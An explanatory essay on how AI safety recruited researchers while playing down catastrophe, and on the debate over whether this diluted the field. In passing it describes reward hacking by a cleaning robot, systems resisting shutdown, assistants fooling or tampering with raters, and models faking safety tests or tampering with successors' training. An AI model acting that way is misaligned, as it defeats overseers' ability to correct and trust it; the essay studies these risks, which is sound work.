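# The argument that recruiting researchers without mentioning catastrophe dilutes AI safety

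## How was AI safety presented to researchers without talk of catastrophe?

AI safety is research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm its makers did not intend. Some people came to it from machine learning, the building of programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, after watching their own systems fail in odd ways. Others, at first mostly outside machine learning, came because they feared that an AI far more capable than people could end human life. In the mid-2010s the field began a serious effort to recruit working scientists, and much of the material that reached them barely mentioned that fear. Critics later argued that this filled AI safety with researchers whose work has little to do with the original danger.

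Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. Alignment is a narrower idea than safety. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, such as one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An aligned system can still do harm if its owner wants it to, and a misaligned system may be harmless while it is weak.

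The worry about catastrophe rests on the difficulty of making an AI that is more capable than its overseers reliably pursue what they intend, when a first failure may be irreversible. In an example from Burden et al., a company trains a text assistant by having people rate its answers and adjusting it toward whatever earns high ratings. This works tolerably well with a weak assistant, because the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. An assistant that knows far more than its raters could also score highly by producing answers that only look good to them, and one able to tamper with the rating process could score higher still. Engineers usually find faults by letting something fail and then repairing it, but this kind of failure could leave them unable to make repairs. People disagree about how likely any of this is. The most complete evaluation that Burden et al. knew of, from 2021,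 put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%.

### A bad reception

The first people to work on AI safety had little contact with those building neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. They reasoned from decision theory and thought experiments. In the best known, Bostrom's, a machine told to make as many paperclips as it can converts the Earth into them. Deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, began to produce startling results in 2012. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dense book that popularized the argument and irritated many AI researchers.

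David Krueger joined the University of Montreal, then one of the few centres of deep learning, as a master's student in 2013. He was already worried about extinction and hoped the experts had good reasons not to be. Over drinks, a labmate asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger answered that he thought it would eat the Earth, and that things were hard to predict after that. He recalled in 2026 that his colleagues looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that anyone had a view on the question. His supervisor Yoshua Bengio, who later signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, attributed the fears to people reading too much science fiction.

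Krueger, now a professor at Montreal, has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. He is only one witness, and a committed one, but records from the time are consistent with his account. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, Conn (2016) describes watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and hearing researchers insist, often adamantly, that only short-term issues deserved discussion. Yet the same researchers kept bringing up control and transparency when discussing their own work. Conn also mentions a comparison made famous by Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who likened worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some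 criticism was also personal. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a sceptic apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Anyone hoping to bring such an audience into AI safety could use open recruitment, which gives the fear of catastrophe as the reason for the work, or reticent recruitment, which leaves that fear out or plays it down. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed several reasons why direct discussion of catastrophe stayed rare. Two were that researchers can explain much of the relevant work more easily through smaller-scale safety problems, and that the idea of extinction by AI first became popular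 as a science-fiction trope.

### The 2015 letter and the document behind it

The Future of Life Institute's first large appeal to scientists was an open letter, which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter followed a private conference that the institute had organised and, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, had funded with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Over 70 people signed at first, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Thousands more signed later.

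The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a short, cheerful letter. It recommends research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that they must do what people want. Its only reference to danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls", and it does not use the words extinction or superintelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed it, as did Bengio and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The letter required so little belief that a scientist who thought the talk of superintelligence was science fiction could sign without contradicting himself.

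The research agenda attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016, first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015), is harder to characterise. It starts with short-term priorities, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, followed by the engineering of dependable software. Long-term priorities come second, and the argument for working on them is deliberately modest. The paper argues that few researchers would say with great confidence that there is a negligible chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks, and that a greater than negligible chance is enough to justify some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

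Russell and colleagues discuss the core difficulty in the second half of the document. They explain that a system choosing the actions that best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from continuing, including people who want to switch it off or change its goals. They call for work on "corrigible" systems, which lack this tendency, and suggest "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody can yet trust. On the possibility that machines might rapidly improve themselves, they mostly quote others. One source is an AAAI panel that was sceptical of such an "intelligence explosion" but wanted more research on it. The bluntest sentence in the document, about superintelligences that could "threaten humanity", is a quotation from a Stanford study. Russell and colleagues also reject the label "anti-AI", which critics had already attached to the agenda.

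Krueger criticized the priorities document almost at once. Bengio had sent his research group a broadcast in which he played down the fears, along with an article critical of the letter. Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely, and that the document failed to convey a proper sense of urgency, which he thought was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". He wanted a radical refocusing of research, not just more of it as in the document. He also pointed his colleagues to the "darker" passages and quoted the one on systems that would avoid being shut down. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In this laboratory at least, the document did lead to an argument about the dangers it had kept in the background, but only because someone who already cared about them pointed out the passage.

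### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did more than any other paper to recast AI safety as ordinary machine learning. Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published it that June. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The definition covers harm at any scale, from a knocked-over vase to the end of the world.

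Amodei and colleagues note on their second page that public discussion has dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. They think "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. They prefer to frame the risk in terms of practical problems with current techniques, and they predict that these problems will matter more as AI grows more capable.

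"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts the problems by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the running example. Much of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

Two of the five problems arise when the designer has written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path, because the objective gives the vase no weight. This is a negative side effect. The obvious repair is to penalise any change to the surroundings, but a robot trained that way would also resist changes made by other people. Reward hacking is the second problem: the system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might shut off its own vision. One rewarded by how much bleach it gets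 through, on the theory that cleaning uses bleach, might pour the bottle down the drain. (AI companies have since met versions of this in their own commercial models.)

The next problem, scalable oversight, arises when the right objective exists but takes too long to check often. Suppose the real test of the robot's work is how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot has to learn from a few full inspections that it may throw out a stray candy wrapper but should set aside a stray phone. The same problem arises with the text assistant and its raters, at a much higher level of ability.

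The remaining two problems concern learning. Safe exploration means trying new things without causing disaster. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means behaving well in conditions unlike those in training, or at least detecting that the conditions have changed. Some of the six had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while assigning high confidence to the wrong transcriptions.

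A graduate student could start on most of this work right away. Amodei and colleagues propose experiments for each problem. In one, an agent must move a block in a toy world full of vases without breaking them, even though no one has told it not to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a critical re-examination from 2024, still describes their taxonomy as commonly cited and uses their definition of an accident as a starting point.

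The technical passages do discuss stronger systems. Amodei and colleagues observe that designers can often correct reward hacking in today's relatively simple systems as they go, without much harm, but that the problem may become more severe with agents that act over longer periods. They suggest "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that reveal a cheating system, but concede that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize them and misbehave less obviously. They add that an agent could have an incentive to coerce or harm a person who supplies its reward. These remarks come close to the core difficulty, but they take up only a few sentences in a long paper, and in the conclusion Amodei and colleagues say only that the risk of "larger accidents" is harder to gauge than the risk of small ones.

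### Tactic or conviction?

These documents show what their authors chose to put first, and that they knew the arguments about catastrophe. Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". They contrast MIRI's more philosophical studies with their own empirical ones, which they expect to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. None of the documents records a decision to keep quiet about extinction in order to win people over, so the claim that there was one is an inference.

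Dario Amodei gave his own reasons in the interview with Conn, two months after the paper came out. He traced his interest in safety to speech recognisers that failed on accented speech and to the Google photo software that had labelled Black people as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. But he said that researchers who wanted to understand how learning systems go wrong should "for now" stick to the kind being built, and that this would better equip them for later scenarios. Olah (2016) made a similar argument in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper. He called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative, and the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Taken at face value, this is a view about how to do science, which someone could hold without any thought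 of recruitment.

The evidence for a tactical motive is circumstantial. Krueger's remark about gaining wider support concerned the 2015 priorities document, and he hedged it with "probably". Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and took part in the same interview, came closer to describing a strategy. He said that since many people care mainly about short-term questions, it was fair to ask what would get action that served both the short and the long term. But Baum did not help write the paper. Its acknowledgements say that a Future of Life Institute grant supported Paul Christiano, one of the six authors, and they thank Krueger, among others, for detailed feedback. This is good evidence that the six had contact with people who feared catastrophe, though it is rather weak evidence about why the paper reads as it does. Conviction and tactics could also have coincided,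 since an author who sincerely preferred concrete problems would have noticed that they were better received.

Krueger hedged less in 2026, when he wrote that the AI safety that entered the mainstream in those years was a "sanitized" version, free of existential risk, that "had to be presented to the rest of the field". By his account, the habit of presenting it this way continued after the hostility that caused it had ended, and well into the 2020s researchers who feared extinction would hint at the subject and wait to see how the other person reacted.

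## What is the dilution charge, and who makes it?

Krueger's complaint about a sanitized field is a mild form of the dilution charge, which is that this kind of recruiting filled AI safety with people who work on something else. Dilution means that a smaller share of a field's people, money or attention goes to the problem its founders set out to solve. In AI safety, that problem is the core difficulty of aligning an AI more capable than its overseers.

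Spelled out in full, the accusation consists of five claims:

1. Recruiters left out the fear of catastrophe, or played it down.
2. A pitch like that draws people who do not fear catastrophe.
3. Such people choose legible near-term problems. (A legible problem, in the writer Wei Dai's sense of the word, is one whose existence and solution reviewers, managers or officials can easily recognise.)
4. Work on those problems does little for the core difficulty.
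5. The newcomers harm core work, meaning research aimed at the core difficulty, and do not merely fail to add to it.

Each of these claims could be false while the others are true. Not mentioning catastrophe may have made no difference to who joined, if the people who joined wanted jobs at AI companies and would have come whatever the pitch. People with no fear of extinction might choose near-term problems, but so might people who fear it deeply, since both need to publish. And near-term work might help with the core difficulty even though nobody did it for that reason.

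The claim about harm needs its own argument, which is easy to skip because a falling share already looks like a loss. Suppose a field has 20 researchers, ten of whom do core work, and it recruits 180 people who study near-term problems. Core work drops from half of the field to 5%, but the same ten people are still doing it. If two of the newcomers later switch to core work, its share is 6%, and more people are doing it than before the recruiting. To show that the recruiting did damage, a critic has to argue that the 180 got in the way of the ten or took places that better recruits would have filled.

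The critics closest to MIRI each make only some of the five claims, so a reader has to combine several critics' arguments to get the whole charge.

### A field of apparent successes

The harshest version of the charge comes from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly able as a person, is likely to kill everyone. He argues that the people working on the problem are making almost no progress. Because the real problems are out of reach, he writes, the field has selected for people who are willing to work in it anyway. Almost all of them choose problems "on which they can appear to succeed" and then publish a paper claiming success. He sees no reason for them to take on harder, less pleasant work that they will fail at if they can get funding without it. He adds that the field lacks a "recognition function",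 a way to tell real progress from apparent progress, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise, which would drown out the little progress being made elsewhere.

Yudkowsky makes a good part of this charge. He asserts that researchers choose problems for how success will look, that the results do not help, and that more of them would do harm. But he does not mention how anyone recruited these people. He describes a filter in which people who see that the problem is beyond them go elsewhere and the rest stay. Someone terrified of extinction who overrated their own ideas would easily pass through it. The incentives he describes, papers and grants, affect everyone in the field, whatever brought them there. He is a well-informed and very pessimistic observer, but he gives no counts and names no papers that he considers noise, so readers have little to check his judgement against.

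The next few points in the 2022 list fit badly with any call for open recruitment. Yudkowsky finds it hard to be hopeful about real alignment work from anyone who waited for someone else to supply a persuasive argument. He doubts that funders could get it by paying "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each, because such people probably would not know where the real difficulties lie and the funders could not judge their work. Reading his list cannot make someone a core researcher, since that takes the ability to write it unprompted. He concedes that very talented people, especially those still in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, have better odds than a random person. But if he is right, a scientist persuaded by a frank warning about extinction in 2015 would have been hardly more useful than one drawn in by the problem of a cleaning robot that breaks vases.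 He thinks the necessary ability is rare and does not know how to teach it, and neither style of recruitment creates more of it.

MIRI hosts a revised version that Yudkowsky last updated in May 2025. It drops those points and keeps the passage about the field nearly word for word, except that researchers are now only "likely to fail" at the harder problems. It also adds text that comes closer to criticizing near-term work as such. Yudkowsky argues there that the lethal problems do not show up in the same way while people are trying to get today's systems working and to stop today's robotic cars from running people over. He concludes that those immediate incentives never force anyone to solve the bigger problems, and says he has seen little eagerness to pursue them without such incentives.

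### What reticence has to do with it

To turn this into a complaint about reticence, someone has to argue for a selection effect, in which a group changes because of who joins and who stays away, without any member changing their mind. For example, a student might hear that AI safety is a set of interesting open problems in machine learning, and join because she likes such problems. She then picks her next project by the standards she arrived with, because nobody has given her any others. She doesn't ask whether a method would still work on a system that was trying to deceive her, because that seems an odd question about an image classifier. This argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that this happened.

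Rob Bensinger of MIRI came closest to blaming the silence itself. He argued in June 2022 that many good introductions to AI risk already existed, yet many machine learning researchers had not heard the argument in any detail. He said researchers who accepted it seldom told their colleagues, because AGI sounds weird and the colleagues might take it as an attack on their field. He listed ways scientists avoid the subject, such as talking vaguely about curing cancer or saying that the future is not their job. He thought the main obstacle was that people were nervous about saying what they privately thought, and he wanted everyone to be much blunter.

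But Bensinger was writing about machine learning as a whole. The discussion had begun with a dispute over whether people at the companies trying to build AGI knew the risks. He was explaining why so few researchers took the danger seriously, not why the safety field took in people who didn't. His reasoning supports mentioning catastrophe when recruiting, because that would spread the argument faster. Someone could accept this reasoning and still think that the researchers recruited without any mention of catastrophe did no harm. In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka doubted that better arguments would do much, because it is very hard to convince people that their own job makes the world worse. Bensinger thought this was only a small part of the explanation. If Habryka was right, franker recruiting would have changed fewer minds than Bensinger hoped.

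Krueger combines more parts of the charge. Besides calling the mainstream version of AI safety sanitized, he wrote in 2026 that most of the AI researchers who took up alignment from about 2020 were not seriously engaged with extinction. He called this a growing issue for the field because, in machine learning, safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. He also thought that the popular methods did little to make AI trustworthy. But he gives a commercial reason for the influx. Language models such as GPT-3 had abilities that took specialised skill to bring out, and alignment methods helped make the models useful. If he is right, product needs drew in the largest wave of unconcerned researchers, who would probably have come whatever the recruiters of 2015 and 2016 had said. He does not say that these researchers should have stayed away.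 He had mixed feelings, and found it incredible to see the subject take off.

The link between motive and choice of problem comes from Paul Christiano, one of Yudkowsky's critics. Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by June 2022, when he answered Yudkowsky's list point by point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He grants that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties. He relates this to people drifting towards whatever is most tractable, and also to "a low level of concern with the long-term future". Even people who think about accidents, he adds, tend to turn to risks that seem more realistic and less like science fiction, and these are much less likely to be existential. Researchers in other fields often choose problems because they look tractable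 or only just out of reach, but alignment's founders chose theirs because it was important, so nobody has made sure that it is soluble.

Christiano is a useful source here because he helped write the best-known paper on near-term safety problems and has no general objection to such work. But his remark about motive is only half a sentence long, he gives no evidence for it, and he does not discuss recruitment.

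### The hard bits

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, has given the fullest account of what the field is supposedly missing. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), he went through about a dozen research plans and asked whether each one addressed what he calls the sharp left turn. At that point, a system's abilities start to carry over to all sorts of tasks far from its training, but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He compares this to evolution. Natural selection in effect trained people to leave descendants, but they invented birth control once they were clever enough.

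One of the plans, Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), came from Christiano's group. While engineers trained a powerful AI, they would also train a second system to report what the first one knew, including whether it had started considering deception. A third system, an adversary, would use the report to provoke the bad behaviour so that training could correct it early. Christiano was on vacation when Soares last tried to understand ELK, so Soares argues with an imaginary version of another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Soares warns that he is probably misunderstanding several of the plans in important ways.

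Soares sets aside whether the parts would work in practice and supposes that the AI takes its sharp left turn. The plan relies on gradient descent to correct the AI, making many small adjustments to the numbers inside a network, each of which improves the network's score. But the AI's new abilities might have come from somewhere else, much as human technology built up through culture rather than genes. More adjustments might then fix the bad behaviour slowly or not at all.

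The reporter might also lose track of what the AI is thinking. Soares imagines a scientist scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution, who has more or less decoded the visual cortex when one species invents language and starts doing topology. A reporter that could follow an alien mind through a change like that would have to be extremely capable itself. Somebody would then have to keep the reporter honest through its own sharp left turn, which is the original problem again. Soares concludes that the plan relies on most of the AI's ability coming from slow, steady training, and that this assumes away the hard part of the problem.

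Soares takes a similar view of the field as a whole. In his experience, most newcomers pursue research with little bearing on the hard problem. Some study a local phenomenon in current systems and call it alignment, which waters down the word and lets them conclude that alignment is easy. At worst they do capabilities work with "a thin veneer of alignment research". He does endorse interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, though part of him expects it to speed up capabilities too. Soares also quotes Bensinger's objection to a plan for making present-day image classifiers more cautious. Bensinger argues that this problem overlaps so little with the AGI problem that moving resources to it from AGI would be wasteful. Together, these points identify specific harms, namely lost resources, false reassurance and faster progress towards the dangerous systems, but they remain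 an impression that Soares himself calls subjective and perhaps unfair.

Soares does not say how the newcomers entered the field, and his own examples suggest that recruiters' silence about catastrophe is unlikely to explain all of the drift away from core work. Several of the plans he criticizes come from researchers for whom preventing AI catastrophe is a main reason for doing the work. Christiano thinks that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. Stuart Armstrong, whose plan involved the image classifiers, expects superintelligence to follow soon after the first AGI, leaving little time to develop safety then. If researchers with these worries also miss the hard bits, fear of catastrophe is not enough to bring people to core work, and Soares might still see a field full of frightened recruits as "wandering off in some other direction".

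Soares and Yudkowsky also differ on how much is lost when a researcher works on the wrong problem. Soares considers the problem "normally hard" and thinks very little effort is going into it. He estimates that three to six people are attempting the kind of basic research on minds that MIRI supports. He would expect them to need a century at the past decade's pace, but he can imagine that one person among fifty might find an insight that solves the whole problem. On this view, every able person who works on something else is a real loss. Yudkowsky thinks the field is currently unable to solve its problems. If so, moving the same people to core work would gain much less.

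### Have the critics found the right problem?

Any estimate of what share of a field does core work depends on a view of what the core difficulty is. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that they know what it is, and much of their case against near-term research follows from their answer.

Yudkowsky starts from what he calls the first critical try, the first use of an AI clever enough to kill everyone. Engineers have to train such a system under safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. But some problems, such as an AI changing its outward behaviour to fool its programmers, will not appear under safe conditions. Yudkowsky guesses, for want of better information, that this problem comes about midway in the natural order of alignment problems, so around half of them would show up only after the AI had begun to hide things. Researchers could try to provoke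 the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the really dangerous ones and reproduce them in a form whose solutions still held outside the laboratory, which he says "sounds possibly kinda hard".

Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try but thinks people can learn something before it. They can build toy models of alignment failures and study deception in advance. If they fail to solve deception, the later problems make no difference, because everyone is dead anyway. If they solve it, they can observe the later problems. So the guess about the halfway point hardly changes the overall odds. He also sees no reason to expect one drastic jump from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises.

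Christiano is blunter about Yudkowsky's confidence, which he thinks rests largely on Yudkowsky's own experience of working on the problem. MIRI had failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that would accept being switched off, but Christiano considers this weak evidence that the idea is unworkable, given how little effort society has spent on alignment. He says that ARC's report on ELK describes at least ten difficulties that are as severe as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. About half of them are also on that list, and he thinks the rest are, if anything, more important. He therefore believes he is working on harder problems than the ones Soares accuses him and others of missing.

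Christiano also replied to Soares directly. He said his group writes down specific ways in which an AI's abilities might reach far beyond its training, such as long chains of logical deduction or continued trial and error in a new environment, and then asks whether a proposed alignment method would keep up. He had found real problems this way but none that looked fatal, and he complained that Soares had described the sharp left turn too vaguely for anyone to test a method against it. John Wentworth, whose research on how minds form concepts was one of the few plans Soares thought addressed the real problem, objected that this approach fails automatically if the hard part is making the problem concrete. Christiano answered that he knew of no difficulty that concrete stories could not capture, but that he would welcome arguments that one existed.

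How diluted the field was depends heavily on who is right. If ELK counts as core work, the field of 2022 was more focused than Soares suggested. If only work on the sharp left turn counts, nearly everything was dilution, including much of what the field's most worried people were doing. But even by his own standard, Christiano thought relatively few researchers were effectively focused on the technical problems most relevant to existential risk.

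People were still arguing about the list in April 2026 on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate. Some argued that because AI had so far improved gradually, developers only need methods that carry over from each model to the next, not methods that work on both GPT-3 and GPT-5.4. Others replied that danger may not grow as smoothly as ability does. Several models in a row could seem harmless, and then a slightly more capable one could fake its way through the safety tests and tamper with the training of its successors.

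## Why would researchers settle on problems that are easy to publish?

Christiano and Soares disagree about what the hard problem is, but both think that most researchers drift away from it. According to the dilution argument, this happens because people who do not fear catastrophe choose legible near-term problems. Career pressures are a more mundane explanation. A doctoral student needs papers, and an employee needs a manager who can see the point of the work, whether or not either of them fears extinction.

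### From a worry to a small experiment

A car maker can crash a test car to learn roughly what would happen on the road, but nobody can safely run an equivalent test on an AI more capable than its overseers.

According to a forum commenter with experience of AI research, researchers who think alignment may be important look for an experiment that would test a hypothesis about it. They can't study the long-term harm directly, so they test an analogue in a toy environment or on a small model and publish the results. When they talk about the work afterwards, they often justify it by the long-term harm. The commenter agreed that some people blur the line between present and future risks to gain power, but thought much of the blurring came about in this more innocent way.

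The vase experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed leaves out much of what makes the original problem hard. A student who finds a penalty that keeps the agent from breaking vases has a real result, which a reviewer can easily check. But the agent does not know that it is being tested, and it cannot behave well now in order to misbehave later. Even an honest student who still cared about the original problem would omit these possibilities, because the experiment has no way to include them.

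The commenter compared this to psychologists who set out to understand the mind but end up running a study on 20 undergraduates because that is all the budget allows. Academics know the pattern and allow for it. The commenter thought AI was unusual because researchers make most of the decisions at the key organisations, so academic habits spread into the business, and nobody there finds it odd that a "long-term safety research" team works mostly on toy problems and short-term ones. The commenter wanted the field to hire more people from information security, who they thought had better habits for thinking about this kind of risk, and fewer with machine learning doctorates. Recruiting from another profession in this way would not require the recruits to be more frightened.

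This is one person's account, with no count of how many papers came about this way. But it explains the drift without any selection effect, since the researcher starts out caring about alignment and still ends up with a toy experiment.

### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a LessWrong post of a few paragraphs from November 2025, that some work on such problems may do harm even when it succeeds. If the work only wasted researchers' time, the loss would be modest.

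Dai argues that company leaders and government policymakers decide when to release a powerful AI. If they can see that a safety problem is unsolved, they are unlikely to deploy the system or let others deploy it. Solving such a legible problem removes their reason to wait, so the release comes sooner. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders do not know that they should worry about these, so they may well deploy the system with the problems still in it. An earlier release leaves less time to solve them. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent catastrophe and may make it more likely, much as work on making AI more powerful does.

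Suppose a company's AI has two dangerous flaws. Researchers will fix the first in 2032 and the second in 2036, but the company's leaders understand only the first, so they launch in 2032, four years too early. If new recruits fix the first flaw by 2029, the company launches then, seven years too early. If someone instead gets the leaders to understand the second flaw, they wait until 2036.

This is why Dai puts explaining obscure problems ahead of solving problems of either kind. A solution to a problem that nobody in charge understands is unlikely to end up in a deployed system. He also expects researchers and funders to overlook many of the same problems, so these get less work than they deserve.

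When readers asked for examples, Dai offered as a legible problem an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons on demand, which any executive can see is unacceptable. He was reluctant to name an illegible one, since most people would not understand it or would decide that it was not a real problem. But a few days later he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025), a list of problems he had spent years trying to explain. One is that AI could give people enormous power, for instance over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, and that this power might corrupt their values or reveal that the values were never very good. Companies seem unlikely to postpone a product because of this problem.

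The example also shows that an illegible problem can lie outside the core difficulty, since an AI could reliably do what its owner intended and still give that owner a corrupting amount of power. In the discussion, Dai criticized MIRI for concentrating too much on AI takeover caused by misalignment, a danger that is highly legible to MIRI but not yet to the public. If MIRI persuaded everyone of that danger and somebody then made a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no reason to hold back, even though many other dangers would remain. So under some conditions Dai's reasoning also counts against work on the core difficulty. Critics of dilution who borrow his argument have to accept this or explain why the core difficulty is an exception.

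### Would leaders wait?

One commenter called the weakest point in the argument the "halt assumption", the belief that powerful people will stop AI development if they can see that alignment problems remain. The commenter noted that such problems plainly did remain and nobody powerful was stopping. About a week after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter expected competition to push leaders to deploy a system even after someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. A third thought that, with the right incentives, people can be amazingly good at missing obvious problems.

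If they are right, the calculation changes. Suppose a rival is about to launch and the company will release its AI in 2030 whatever state it is in. Recruits who fix the first flaw by 2029 then no longer bring the release forward, and their only effect is that the AI goes out with one dangerous flaw instead of two.

Dai replied that his argument could be restated for whatever problems are "actually likely to gate deployment". The restated argument is still logical, but it covers much less work. Dai had thought of the original argument while trying to understand why he felt bad about Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Carlsmith was to help with Anthropic's model spec, the document describing how its AI should behave. A commenter thought it extremely unlikely that the company would slow down because the document was mediocre.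 The commenter argued that without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse document that made a takeover more likely.

The same goes for much of the research that followed the 2016 paper. No company was delaying a product until someone solved problems such as training a simulated agent not to break vases. Dai's restated argument therefore gives little reason to think that such research did harm, though it may still have wasted talent. The argument is stronger against work on faults that would embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits, because a company might delay a release over those.

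The commenter who defended Carlsmith's work also thought Dai had the timing wrong. The best moment for safety research may be just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can produce the bad behaviour in experiments and test remedies on it. By then the problem will be legible, for the same reason it will be easier to work on. Someone else thought a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris already contained most of Dai's idea. In their paraphrase, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies are not yet working on but will probably recognise by the time they are about to deploy an AI that could transform the world. Researchers who start early can have an answer ready when the companies want one.

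On that approach, researchers and Dai can agree about neglected problems and still choose different ones to work on. Many researchers who study current systems think their subject is obscure to executives now but will become obvious as AI improves. Dai expects some philosophical problems to stay obscure until it is too late.

Other readers wondered whether some problems are obscure because they matter less. In the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a sceptic suggested that the longer a problem goes without a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, the more likely it is that no such story exists. The sceptic had not noticed many problems moving from esoteric to compelling, and thought some problems on Dai's list could wait until after people had built an aligned AI. Dai had said that some of his problems had become more legible over the years, perhaps partly through his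 own efforts. Neither tracked a set of once-obscure problems to see how many turned out to matter, which would have been a better test than their impressions.

John Wentworth reached a conclusion like Dai's for a different reason. He was suspicious of any argument that people should forgo a straightforward improvement because others will respond to it badly. He worried instead that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training an assistant on people's ratings of its answers. He didn't explain how this happens, but presumably he meant that raters may reward answers that only look good. His objection applies whether or not leaders would have waited, but it depends on the method hiding more than it fixes, and he gave no evidence on that in the discussion.

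The thread also contains comments credited to Rohin Shah, Daniel Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky. These come from a summary by Google's chatbot Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a reader posted as an example of the chatbot's "wild hallucinations", so they should not count as those people's views.

### Do worried researchers choose differently?

Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, discussed the choice of problems in a 2023 exchange. Oliver Habryka argued there that much of the field was mainly trying to make alignment "seem legit" to outsiders, which is a different goal from solving it. He put the share at about 70%, counting money and full-time staff. Another participant put it at 10 to 20%. The estimates differ so widely partly because the two may have had different people in mind, and neither could measure anyone's aims.

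Habryka had placed all of DeepMind's safety work in this category. Shah called that pretty wild and estimated that such work took up about 10% of the effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams. The share had been closer to 20% during a project on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its designers intended. Part of that project was collecting examples to convince other people that the problem was real. Habryka said he had formed his impression from talking to Shah, and they decided that Habryka had probably taken a remark about one project to be about the whole team.

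Shah thought the 10% was a good thing to do. He had argued about three years earlier that knowing how to align an AI is useless if the people who build AI do not use the method, so safety researchers need credibility with them. This reason for doing legible work appeals especially to researchers who fear catastrophe, because others have less cause to care whether the builders listen. The 10% is not a fixed quota, though. Shah has also explained that his team prefers gaining knowledge to advocacy without ruling advocacy out, and that the distinction matters most for internal decisions, such as how much time to spend building influence to get safety measures into products.

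Funders who fear catastrophe have also backed efforts to gain legitimacy. Habryka helped to run the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce extreme risks. He said it had supported more independent researchers whose main plan was close to making the field look legitimate than researchers with a direct plan for alignment. In his experience, legitimacy was the most common reason people gave for doing a doctorate, and the fund had paid for many doctorates. Many of the applicants probably feared catastrophe too.

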